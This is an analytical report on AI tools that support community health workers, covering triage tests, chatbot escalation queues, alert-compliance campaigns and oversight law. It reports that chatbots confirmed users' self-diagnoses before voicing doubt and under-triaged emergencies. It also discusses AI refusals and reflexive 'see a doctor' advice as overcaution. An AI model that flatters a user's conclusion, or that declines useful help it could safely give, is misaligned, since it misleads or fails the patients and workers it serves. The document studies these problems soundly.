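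Earlier versions are more specific about refusals and medicine. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked models to follow instructions except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as is safe. OpenAI also listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice" from the February 2025 version. This was a developer-level rule, so a company building a health app could change it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he finds the latest version similar to its predecessor in practice.

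"Express uncertainty" ranked lower in that list, as a guideline, which is a weak default that context can implicitly override. A developer who asks for short, confident answers to fit a small screen might unintentionally remove the model's hedges.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, which the abstention rule depends on. Unless the health programme tells the model that the user is a trained worker and that the nearest doctor is three hours away, "see a doctor" looks like easy advice to follow. The same document acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a programme has to test the app rather than rely on the published rules.

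Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats excessive caution as a real drawback. Whatever a developer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, and point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It doesn't have to explain why it can't help. A frontline health worker would need that explanation too, because whom she should turn to next depends on whether the tool declined because of a policy or because it was unsure of the diagnosis.

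### Missed emergencies and needless trips

OpenAI's stated aims for health answers sound right for triage. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that the company wants its models to identify missing context, communicate uncertainty honestly, and make clear when someone needs medical care.

Tests show how hard that last aim is. In one, ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot, judged how urgently patients needed care in 60 written cases. Three physicians had independently chosen the right answers, which ranged from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now", and they largely agreed. The testers ran 16 versions of each case, changing details such as the patient's race or sex, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had transport. The chatbot did best on moderately urgent cases and worst on the least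 and most urgent ones. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than a trip to the emergency department.

For cases at the top of such a scale, the tool can only err by advising too little care, and for cases at the bottom, only by advising too much. Poor results at both ends therefore mean that the same tool misses emergencies and makes needless referrals. A model that tends to advise "see a doctor in the next day or two" whenever it is unsure would produce this pattern. That advice looks cautious, but it wastes the time of a family whose child has a cold and is far too slow for a baby who is struggling to breathe.

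The AI data company Pareto AI ran a smaller test of whether models express doubt early enough. It asked GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions in which a user had already settled on a diagnosis, such as whether dizziness was "just a panic attack". A model passed if it acknowledged uncertainty in its first two sentences, before any yes or no. Two of the three confirmed the diagnosis first. Newer models have since replaced all three. A reply that confirms first may still give safe advice further down, but a worker who reads slowly may not get that far.

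Both tests put written questions to a chatbot. Neither measured how often a model refuses a trained health worker, or whether the families she advises then go to a clinic.

### When there is no doctor to consult

The case for a cautious tool is strongest where workers are least able to correct it. ASHAs in Rajasthan said they would follow 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers. If workers are unlikely to challenge a wrong "treat at home", the tool has to withhold more of its doubtful advice. A flawed tool can also repeat the same mistake in every village that uses it, while a worker's mistake affects only her own patients.

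One argument against declining is that a village patient may then get only the health worker's guess, whatever the drug shop sells, or nothing, while a patient in a town would see a doctor. The poorest families lose the most because they are the least able to pay for a trip to one.

Which side is right depends largely on whether families act on doubt. Imagine 100 children about whom the tool is unsure, 10 of them seriously ill. The tool could show "cannot tell, see a doctor" for all of them, or it could make its best guess and show "refer" for 30, including seven of the sick ones. Suppose that 80% of families travel when they hear a firm "refer":

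| What the tool shows | Families who travel | Sick children who reach a doctor | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" for all 100 | 80% | 8 | 72 |
| "Cannot tell" for all 100 | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| "Refer" for 30 | 80% | 5.6 | 18.4 |

If families take "cannot tell" as seriously as "refer", declining to answer gets more sick children to a doctor than giving the tool's best guess, but it also leads to many more trips. If only half of the families told "cannot tell" travel, the best guess gets slightly more sick children to a doctor and spares most families the journey. None of the studies described here measured how many families travel after being told "cannot tell", but a programme could find out by following up a few hundred of them.

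The tool can give a partial answer when it shouldn't give a full one. It can decline to judge whether a boy has malaria and still tell the worker to count his breaths, check whether he can drink, and look for a stiff neck. If a policy bars the tool from giving doses, it can give the worker a phone number to call.

The app should also ask whether the family can reach the clinic today. If they can't, "see a doctor" is useless, and the worker needs the best available advice for the night: how to keep the boy drinking, which signs mean the family must find transport at any hour, and when she should come back to check on him.

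## Where does a disagreement or a refusal go next?

When a tool declines to answer, or a worker thinks its advice is wrong, the case has to reach someone with the time and knowledge to help. In a test with ASHAs in Rajasthan, the WhatsApp assistant ASHABot passed on 264 questions it couldn't answer to the nurse-midwives who supervise the ASHAs. The ASHAs received an agreed answer to only 19 of them, after an average of about 59 hours.

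### 264 questions and 19 answers

Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, describe 107 days of use by 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training. The system works like this:

1. An ASHA types or speaks a question in Hindi, or taps a suggested one.
2. The software searches a collection of government guidelines and ASHA handbooks that doctors have checked.
3. If it finds relevant information, GPT-4 writes an answer from it. Otherwise, the ASHA sees "I don't know".
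4. The software sends the unanswered question to several nurse-midwives.
5. Once three of them agree, the ASHA gets their answer. If too few reply or the vote is tied, the software asks more of them.
6. Doctors can add the new answer to the collection, so the next ASHA who asks gets it at once.

Ramjee and colleagues forwarded only the questions the bot declined to answer, to limit the nurse-midwives' workload. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions, and the bot declined 16% of them. Each nurse-midwife still received more than four prompts a day. The nurse-midwives accepted 1,491 of the 6,915 prompts. Each question drew an average of 2.28 replies, fewer than the three needed for a consensus.

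Only 7% of the questions produced a consensus, and too few replies may not have been the only reason. If the replies had been spread across the questions at random, about 40% of the questions would have had three or more, so many replies probably disagreed or didn't answer the question.

The nurse-midwives had reasons for staying silent. Nobody paid them for the extra work, and some feared blame for a wrong answer. They found some questions too basic and others too vague, such as one about a dose that didn't say whether the patient was a mother or a newborn. They had no way to ask for clarification. They also sent no replies after five in the afternoon.

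ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere by the time one came. One ASHA had asked about accidentally giving infants too much iron syrup, and when the bot couldn't help, a health officer reassured her. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* reports that 869 ASHAs have since joined and that the nurses' answers arrive "within hours". The service may have become faster, but the article gives no figures to confirm it.

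### Misheard questions and missing objections

Some of the forwarded questions did not need a nurse. About 38% were voice messages, and the speech software sometimes misheard them. It transcribed the BCG vaccine as "BCC", and the Hindi word for "weight" as the word for a devotional song. After a pilot, the team showed the transcription beside "I don't know" so an ASHA could see the mistake and ask again.

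This feature is useful and easy to add, though it made some ASHAs trust the bot less. One stopped using voice messages to ask which vaccine to give, because a misheard word could lead her to give the wrong one. That seems sensible. Ramjee and colleagues also suggest letting the ASHA rephrase an unclear question before a nurse-midwife receives it.

An ASHA who disagreed with an answer had no such route, because the bot forwarded a question only when it found no answer. In a 15-minute training session, a field worker had told the ASHAs to report mistakes and to consult their nurse-midwife when unsure, but few saw a need to. Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, 17 reported no conflict between the bot's answers and what they knew. They tended to believe the bot over their nurse-midwife, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry.

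The bot's most active user, an ASHA, objected when it advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She had always understood that they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the bot was right, so the two of them reached the wrong answer even though the ASHA had noticed the conflict and raised it with someone.

A human second opinion is not always an improvement. In Rwanda, researchers collected more than 5,000 questions from community health workers and compared answers from AI systems and local clinicians, according to CHW Central (2026). The AI answers were generally better, and *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that they were over 500 times cheaper per response. But a nurse on the phone can ask what the patient has taken today, and a comparison of written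 answers doesn't measure the value of asking.

### How quickly a backlog forms

Let *E* be the number of cases that workers or the tool escalate each day, and *R* the number that somebody can resolve. If *E* is larger than *R*, the backlog grows by *E* − *R* a day. After *t* days, a new case at the back of the queue waits about

(*E* − *R*) × *t* / *R* days.

In Rajasthan, *E* was about 2.5 and *R* about 0.18. The backlog reached 245 questions by the end, and the nurse-midwives would have needed nearly four years to clear it at rate *R*. If all 869 ASHAs asked as often as the first 20, the bot would forward about 107 questions a day. If each question needed three replies and each nurse-midwife replied about once every two days, answering them all would take about 650 nurse-midwives.

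A triage programme could run into the same problem with far more urgent cases. Suppose 200 CHWs each see three sick children a day, and the tool declines to answer for one child in ten. That makes 60 calls a day. One nurse taking ten-minute calls for six hours a day can handle 36. After five days, 120 families are waiting, and the next family to call will wait more than three days.

A second nurse raises the capacity to 72 calls, which is enough on average, but calls come in bunches. For a single nurse, with calls arriving at random and varying randomly in length, the average wait is the average call length multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of her time that she is busy. With ten-minute calls, the wait is 10 minutes if she is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80% and more than three hours at 95%. If two nurses shared the 60 calls, the average wait would be about 23 minutes.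 Idle time keeps the wait short, so a manager who fills it with other work would make callers wait longer.

Laboratories have limited capacity too. If a threshold sends 33 people a day to a laboratory that can do 30 sputum tests a day, 60 samples will be waiting after 20 days.

This also complicates the rule for when a tool should decline, which treats the burden of passing on a case as fixed even though each extra case lengthens the wait for everyone behind it. A programme that can't add staff may have to let the tool answer more doubtful cases.

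### Do referred patients arrive?

The share of patients who complete a referral ranges from almost none to nearly all. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a systematic review, found a median completion rate of 67% across six studies. In one programme in Sierra Leone, about 90% of patients with severe malaria went to the health centre, but only 1% of those with a negative malaria test did. A fever with a negative test is probably the closest case in these studies to a tool's "cannot tell", so families may take such a refusal much less seriously than a firm "refer".

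Distance and money explain part of the variation. In an urban South African settlement, 87% to 95% of referred infants reached a clinic, according to *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals*. *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* describes a Ugandan programme in which fewer than half of referred children arrived, and those who had received a first treatment from the CHW were less likely to go. A family may stay at home if the first dose makes the child look better, as could also happen with the fever syrup.

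*Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues, 2018) followed 136 referred children elsewhere in rural Uganda. Three quarters reached the local health centre, and 89% got care somewhere. The share reaching the health centre was 79% on weekdays and 58% at weekends, when some families expected it to be closed. Staff admitted about a third of the children and sent about a fifth home without any new medicine.

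That last group may reflect over-referral, although a child can need an examination without needing medicine. In *AI brings specialist support to rural health posts* (Zekarias, 2026), an Ethiopian health worker says she used to refer patients she could have treated, because she lacked confidence and had no quick way to check. Some had already travelled for hours to reach her.

The most worrying figures concern children with dangerously little oxygen in their blood. Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, ran a trial at 172 government clinics in India and Tanzania. Some clinics received pulse oximeters, small devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Some in Tanzania also received software that guided staff through the national guidelines. The guidance recommended urgent referral for any child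 with a reading below 90%. This is what happened to such children aged two months to five years:

| | India, oximeter | Tanzania, oximeter | Tanzania, oximeter and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading below 90% | 79 | 91 | 93 |
| Referred urgently | 14 | 16 | 46 |
| Reached a hospital | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Admitted | 1 | 3 | 8 |

With an oximeter alone, staff referred 30 of 170 children. Nine reached a hospital, and four were admitted. In Tanzania, the software roughly tripled both referrals and arrivals, but nine in ten of the children still did not reach a hospital. The clinic records may leave out referrals that families refused. In Kenya and Senegal, Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, found that staff referred only 11% of children in this age group whose readings warranted referral.

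### Help by telephone

A phone call avoids some of ASHABot's difficulties, because the nurse can ask a question back and the worker has her answer before she leaves the house. In Uganda, a call centre with four nurses and two clinical officers supported about 3,500 CHWs during the pandemic. Kok, Terra and colleagues (2023), in *Using telehealth to support community health workers in Uganda during COVID-19*, counted 35,553 calls in its first 16 months. In a survey, 93% of CHWs who had used it felt they got the help they needed to treat their patient. The study didn't measure whether patients did better.

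Calls rose from 850 in April 2020 to more than 5,200 in June 2021. If the same six people were still answering them, five days a week, each took about 40 calls a day. Some calls were only about supplies or meetings, and these could delay a worker with a sick child in front of her. The centre was also closed for about 40% of the week, including nights.

In Ethiopia, the charity Last Mile Health and the health ministry gave the AI to the clinical supervisors who answer CHWs' phone calls, and the supervisors consult it during the call. By March 2026, more than 650 CHWs had used the service for over 6,700 consultations, with a "90% resolution rate". "Resolution" here means that the worker got the guidance she asked for, which could still have been wrong. Zekarias reports a much higher count, 18,000 calls in the first two months, and says about 6,000 patients were treated closer to home.

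The next step is to give CHWs the tool directly. That will shorten the queue, but it will also remove the person who would have heard a CHW say the advice didn't fit. One worker also told Zekarias that the screen stays blank without mobile data. In Zanzibar, the non-profit D-tree has instead built a chatbot for supervisors. *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* reports that 95% of these supervisors say they are more confident about answering CHWs' questions accurately.

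There is little trial evidence for choosing between these services. A Cochrane review, *Mobile technologies to support healthcare provider to healthcare provider communication*, found no trial with CHWs that reported how long patients waited for treatment. *A Telehealth-supported, Integrated care with CHWs, and MEdication-access (TIME) Program for Diabetes* reports a randomised trial in which CHWs met a physician by video every week and patients' blood sugar improved. The programme also included group visits and help with getting medicines, so the video meetings alone may not explain the improvement. Weekly meetings are also too infrequent for urgent cases, such as a sick child who needs care the same night.

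### Who replies, and what if nobody does?

Programmes can combine several designs for handling escalated cases. Each has a price:

| Design | Cost to the patient | Cost to the clinic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person and a time limit | A wait, up to the limit | Someone on duty each shift, with a deputy | Used with hospital patients, not CHWs |
| A separate route for urgent cases | Longer waits for urgent cases sorted as routine | Staff available at all hours | A trial of a wider service for mothers |
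| Expert review after the AI has answered | Wrong advice until the correction comes | Staff to read every conversation | A trial that began in 2025 |
| A safe default if nobody replies | Some needless trips | More patients on busy days | Calculated for failed oxygen readings |
| Workers may raise urgency but not lower it alone | Needless trips, or a wait for a second opinion | A call for each referral in doubt | None of these studies tested it |

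CataractBot, a chatbot for cataract patients at a hospital in Bangalore, uses the same software framework as ASHABot but assigns each question to a particular doctor. The patient sees the chatbot's draft at once, marked as unverified, and the doctor, a surgeon, taps "yes" to approve it or "no" to correct it. After three hours without a response, the software also sends the question to a second doctor, and after six hours it reminds both. Following feedback from the doctors, the team added lists of overdue questions, sent three times a day (*CataractBot*, 2024). In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) report that five doctors and two coordinators checked 92% of the responses over 24 weeks.

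Naming one doctor probably helped, because in Rajasthan each nurse-midwife could assume that another would reply. But approving a draft is also quicker than writing an answer, and the hospital's experts had fewer than two questions a day each. They often overlooked questions about a particular patient because answering these wouldn't improve the chatbot's collection of answers, and all triage questions are about a particular patient. A three-hour limit is also too long for many triage questions, so a village programme should base its limit on when the last bus leaves or the clinic closes.

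Urgent cases need a way to skip the queue. PROMPTS, a Kenyan text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, uses AI to assign each question a priority. It answers about 86% of questions automatically, and staff reply to high-priority messages within a minute, day and night. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at 40 health facilities that found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. The trial tested the whole service, including reminders and general advice, so the urgent route may still be worth having. However, if a mother plays down her baby's symptoms, the AI may put her message in the ordinary queue. A child with convulsions shouldn't wait for a reply, and the worker can call the clinic while the family is on its way.

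These routes depend on the worker asking for help, and an ASHA who treats the bot as an authority may not ask. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a telephone service that reviews the AI's advice even if the worker doesn't question it. The AI answers a health worker's question immediately, and medical experts read the transcript within the hour. If the advice was unsafe, an expert calls the worker, who then has to reach the patient. The experts could catch errors that nobody in the village noticed, but they wouldn't know about facts that didn't come up in the call.

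Sometimes no reply will come, and the health worker will need a default to follow. In Rajasthan, a default would have decided 93% of the forwarded questions, so it deserves as much thought as the advice itself. A study in Bangladesh shows why missing information shouldn't automatically lead to treatment at home. In *Risk and accuracy of outpatient-identified hypoxaemia for death among suspected child pneumonia*, McCollum, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) followed 3,848 infants, 67 of whom had a failed oximeter reading. Those 67 were about 11 times as likely to die within two weeks as infants with normal readings, though with so few deaths the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 41. Referring infants after a failed reading, as well as those with low readings or other danger signs, would have flagged 13 of the 24 who died instead of 10. It would also have added about 54 referrals among the roughly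 3,800 who survived.

A failed reading may itself be a sign of illness, but a worker learns nothing about the child from a nurse's failure to reply. The default when no reply comes should therefore depend on what the worker already knows. For the feverish boy, it could be "If nobody has replied by three o'clock, take him to the clinic." For an older child with a mild rash, it could be to stay at home and look again tomorrow. Defaults that send patients to the clinic can add to crowding, because nurses are most likely to miss messages when the clinic is full.

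### Easy to raise, harder to lower

Under asymmetric authority, a worker can always make a case more urgent but needs a second person's agreement to make it less urgent. The tuberculosis rule "symptoms or score" already allows the first. The argument for requiring agreement is that wrongly cancelling a referral can lead to a death, while wrongly adding one usually means a lost day and a bus fare.

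Suppose a worker follows the rule while using the invented fever tool on 1,000 children. She doubts 40 of the "treat at home" outputs, including four of the 10 that are wrong, and 60 of the "refer" outputs, including six for children who are ill. If she calls a nurse about those 60, the nurse correctly agrees to keep 43 of the 54 well children at home, but wrongly agrees to keep three of the six sick children there.

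| Rule | Sick children left at home | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 10 | 180 |
| Worker may change anything | 12 | 162 |
| Worker may only raise urgency | 6 | 216 |
| Worker may also lower it if the nurse agrees | 9 | 173 |

Compared with leaving every decision to the worker, the asymmetric rule results in three fewer sick children being left at home, but adds 11 needless trips and 60 phone calls. If the clinic can't take the calls and the referrals stand, the results in the last row become those in the row above it. That is safer still for the sick children, but 54 more families make a needless journey than if the worker decided alone.

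Asymmetric authority could also guard against false reassurance. In the trial by Beynon and colleagues, severe complications in children over two months old were slightly more common at clinics with oximeters than at clinics without them (0.3% compared with 0.1%). A normal reading may have reassured staff about children who had other danger signs, or chance differences between the clinics may explain the result. Under this rule, a normal reading couldn't cancel a danger sign unless a second person agreed.

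But often a parent lowers the urgency by declining a referral. Beynon and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which 81% of caregivers of children with severe pneumonia declined a referral, although the researchers offered help with the journey. A rule that binds only the worker doesn't help these children. The worker should make the same call to the nurse when a family refuses to go, so that the nurse can advise on treatment for the night and arrange for somebody to see the child in the morning.

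## Should programmes reward workers for following the AI or for questioning it?

Programmes should reward workers for good decisions about AI advice, which means measuring more than how often they follow it. Penda Health in Nairobi ranked its clinical officers by how often they left red alerts unresolved, and errors in their notes fell. The charity Last Mile Health wants community health workers to question and override AI. Both approaches have a good case, and the choice between them depends mainly on how often the alerts are wrong and whether anyone reviews why workers reject them.

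### Penda's campaign against ignored alerts

When Penda introduced the new version of AI Consult in early 2025, its managers tracked the "left in red" rate most closely. When an officer changes her plan after a red alert, the software rechecks the record, and the colour usually turns yellow or green if she has fixed the problem. A visit counts as left in red if the last check of any part of the record is still red.

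The software also ran silently for officers who couldn't see its alerts, so Korom and colleagues could compare them with officers who could. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that officers with access to the alerts were taking little notice of them. They may have missed the alerts, left them unread or decided against following them. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound and began a campaign to get officers to act on them.

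Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others every week. Training sessions used real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Each officer learned her own left-in-red rate and which tenth of her peers she fell into, which surprised many of them. Managers also recognised officers and clinics that used the tool well. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to type during the visit.

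| Share of visits | Start of rollout | End of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, officers who saw alerts | 35–40% | 20% |
| Left in red, officers who didn't | 35–40% | 40% |
| First check red, officers who saw alerts | 45% | 35% |
| First check red, officers who didn't | 45–50% | 45–50% |

The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could be chance, to 13% during the campaign. Penda also reviewed 12 safety reports. Acting on the software's warnings might have prevented harm in six, and its advice had not created a new danger in any of the 12. One report concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. The software had produced several red alerts about the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer was in the group that couldn't see them.

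The case for rewarding compliance is that most ignored alerts are probably oversights rather than considered objections, so a manager who praises workers' independent judgement when they ignore alerts may mostly be praising inattention. In the later Nairobi trial, reviewers found clinical justification for only 18 of 232 rejected red alerts.

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, though, because Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month. The median visit took 16.4 minutes for officers who saw alerts and 13.0 minutes for those who did not. The officers with the highest left-in-red rates had slipped back by the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu (2026) also urges caution, pointing out that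 two studies of Penda's tool had different results.

### Why others want workers to push back

The first of Last Mile Health's 2026 principles for AI in community health is that programmes should teach workers what a tool can't do and encourage them to override recommendations that go against their judgement. The charity cites a Community Health Impact Coalition survey of more than 200 CHWs in 12 countries. Four in five already used AI in their daily work, half had received no training or very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override it. The other five in six may be too confident, like many of the workers in the pneumonia interviews.

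Objections also improve the tool for everyone. Penda's officers could rate each response with a thumbs up or down, and about 13% of their ratings in the first two weeks were negative. Staff used the officers' feedback to stop the software from prompting for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Negative ratings then settled at 4% to 7%. If the officers had ticked boxes just to comply with the software, Penda would have learned much less about its faults.

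Officers still complained in writing that the advice departed from Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks, and that giving a single immediate dose triggered a red alert for incomplete treatment. An officer who was right about any of these could lower her left-in-red rate only by following the advice anyway or finding wording that the software accepted.

Monitoring may discourage workers from objecting. Vota advises programmes to "design for contestability, not compliance" and to keep tools that support workers separate from tools that report on them. The ASHABot trial in Rajasthan suggests why. Ramjee and colleagues found that a few ASHAs asked as many questions as they could because they wrongly thought they were being graded. Another avoided asking about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to her. If programmes did rank workers, the effect could be stronger.

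Last Mile Health reports that studies in Ethiopia found only about a third of cases at community level received correct treatment. If a worker there disagrees with a good tool, she is probably wrong. She still has a reason to stop and ask, but calling a supervisor would be safer than overriding the tool.

### The same score for good and bad judgement

A left-in-red rate treats a justified override and a careless one as the same failure. Here are three invented officers who each receive 100 red alerts, 10 of them wrong:

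| Officer | Alerts left in red | Wrong alerts rejected | Right alerts rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects with care | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Rejects carelessly | 12 | 1 | 11 | 20 |

A ranking would put the first officer at the top and the other two level, although the second makes the fewest mistakes.

The ideal share of visits left in red is roughly the share that start red multiplied by the share of red alerts that are wrong. About 35% of visits started red at the end of Penda's rollout. If 4.2% of red alerts are wrong, as reviewers in the later trial estimated, a perfect officer would leave about 1.5% of visits in red. Nearly all of the 20% of visits that Penda's officers left in red would then be mistakes. But if 40% of the alerts were wrong, which is closer to the figure for all of the LLM's advice in Kano, a perfect officer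 would leave 14% of visits in red, and many of the unresolved alerts could be defensible.

Independent physicians found a diagnosis error in only 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis. They found testing errors in 29% of visits that ended with a red alert for tests and 31% of those that ended green, which is no clear difference, although the red group was small. A manager who pushed officers to clear every red alert about tests would therefore have had little reason to expect better testing.

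A target also gives workers a reason to satisfy the software without helping the patient. If the pulse is not recorded, a red alert appears, and an officer can clear it by taking the pulse or by typing a plausible number. Korom and colleagues report no such falsification, but their results include a milder warning sign. Physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with AI Consult, while two LLMs rating the notes found 19% and 22% fewer. The officers had spent weeks writing notes for an LLM to check, and one explanation the researchers offer for the gap is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it.

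Frequent rankings would also be unfair because they would partly reflect chance. The typical officer in the AI group had about 35 visits a week in the study. If her true left-in-red rate were 20%, her observed rate in a given week could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

### What a fairer measure would need

Programmes first need to record why a worker rejected an alert. Recording the reason has to be quick, because workers in Kano reported almost no LLM errors when each report required a written explanation. At Penda, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating took one tap, and officers still rated only one response in eight. After a rejected alert, a short menu could offer "not available here", "patient declined", "the record is missing something" and "I disagree". "Not available here" is a problem for the supply manager to fix, and counting it against the worker would teach her to order a test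 that nobody can do.

The second is a review of some of the decisions, including those where the worker followed the alert. If reviewers look only at overrides, they will miss workers who accept bad advice. A network with 1,000 visits a day, 20% of them left in red, could review 10 of those 200 visits and 10 in which the worker had cleared a red alert. If two physicians each spent five minutes on every sampled visit, the review would take a combined three hours and twenty minutes of their time a day.

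Two reviewers are necessary because physicians disagree. In the Penda study, pairs of physicians who rated the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. A programme also shouldn't leave the review entirely to people who are promoting the tool. Penda's own quality team rated the first version of AI Consult in 100 visits and found no unsafe responses, but the physicians who later reviewed that version found harmful recommendations in about 8% of visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 visits would be less than one in a thousand, though the two groups may have defined harm differently.

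Even good reviews are a weak measure of one person's ability to spot wrong alerts. At the rates above, an officer would see a wrong red alert only about once every two weeks, so seeing 20 would take most of a year. Programmes can therefore use reviews to assess the tool and the programme itself, but practice cases with known answers are a better test of each worker. Coaches can still discuss individual overrides with a worker, provided they judge the decision on what she knew at the time and not on how the patient fared.

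For ASHAs, there may be no detailed record to review, so a supervisor could phone a few families or ask the clinic what it found when a referred child arrived. Programmes should be especially careful about linking pay to agreement with an app, because ASHAs already depend on payments for completed tasks.

### Who answers for the harm?

The nurse-midwives who answered questions for ASHABot got no bonus for agreeing with anyone, but fear of blame still affected what they did. Most ignored questions they couldn't answer rather than admit on record that they didn't know. One told Ramjee and colleagues, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer." The same nurse-midwife left a question about walking during pregnancy unanswered because the safe amount depends on the pregnancy and a wrong reply could cause harm. A minority felt less exposed because the bot combined several people's answers.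 Ramjee and colleagues leave open who should be accountable when such a system makes a mistake.

Records of alerts create a similar imbalance. If an officer rejects a red alert and the patient dies, the record contains a warning she acknowledged. If she follows a wrong alert, she can say she did what the software advised. An officer who wants to protect herself will follow advice she doubts, and a ranking that rewards compliance gives her another reason to.

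Some evidence suggests that outsiders would judge her this way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged doctors who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected it were not judged more favourably than those who accepted it. The participants were judging American doctors, and an ASHA is more likely to face an angry supervisor or family than a jury. Even so, a programme that wants her to object should tell her beforehand that a reasonable override won't count against her.

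### Learning from the tool, or losing skill

Penda's figures suggest that people can learn from following advice. The share of visits that started red fell only among officers who saw alerts, and it fell for treatment alerts too. Korom and colleagues conclude that these officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. The officers had probably also learned what to write, since their notes grew from about 500 to 600 characters. Notes in the other group grew from about 400 to 490, so longer notes alone probably don't explain the difference between the groups.

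Using AI may make doctors worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found the growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, but the drop is large for experienced specialists.

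The danger for an ASHA is slightly different, because she may never acquire the skill. If an app tells her from her first week which children to refer, she gets little practice at deciding for herself and will be poorly prepared to notice a mistake or to cope when the phone's battery is flat.

Penda can already check for lost skill by hiding the alerts from a few officers for a week, keeping the software running silently, and seeing whether more visits start with a red alert. Managers would have to watch for dangerous cases, since one of the hidden alerts might be for something like the young adult's chest pain.

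### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rule on overseeing AI, but it doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight article in the EU's AI Act. Developers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

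- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

Nothing in this list forbids a target for how many cases workers leave in red. But if overriding the AI damages a worker's standing, she has little practical ability to disregard its output, even if the rules allow it.

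The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. The rules for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened a separate duty on training, so organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is good enough.

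Triage tools can fall under either date. The European Commission's *Essential Services* counts emergency-department software as high-risk under the list of uses if it prioritises patients without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software that diagnoses is more likely to count as a medical device and get the later date. But Germany's association of testing companies warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

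The EU AI Act covers companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A tool sold and used only in Nairobi or Rajasthan would normally fall outside it.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health applies more widely but is not binding. The first of its six principles is human autonomy, which means people should stay in control of medical decisions. The Indian Council of Medical Research took a similar position in its 2023 ethical guidelines, which are also advisory.

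Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, Nigeria's of 2023 and Rwanda's 2021 law on personal data give people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. India's 2023 data-protection law has no equivalent. The right belongs to the patient, not the worker, and the word "solely" leaves a large gap. If a frontline worker taps "acknowledge" and sends the child home, the programme can say that a person made the decision, even if she had no realistic way to decide otherwise.

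### Oversight without the means to oversee

That gap is the basis of a common criticism of human oversight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for a system they have little control over.

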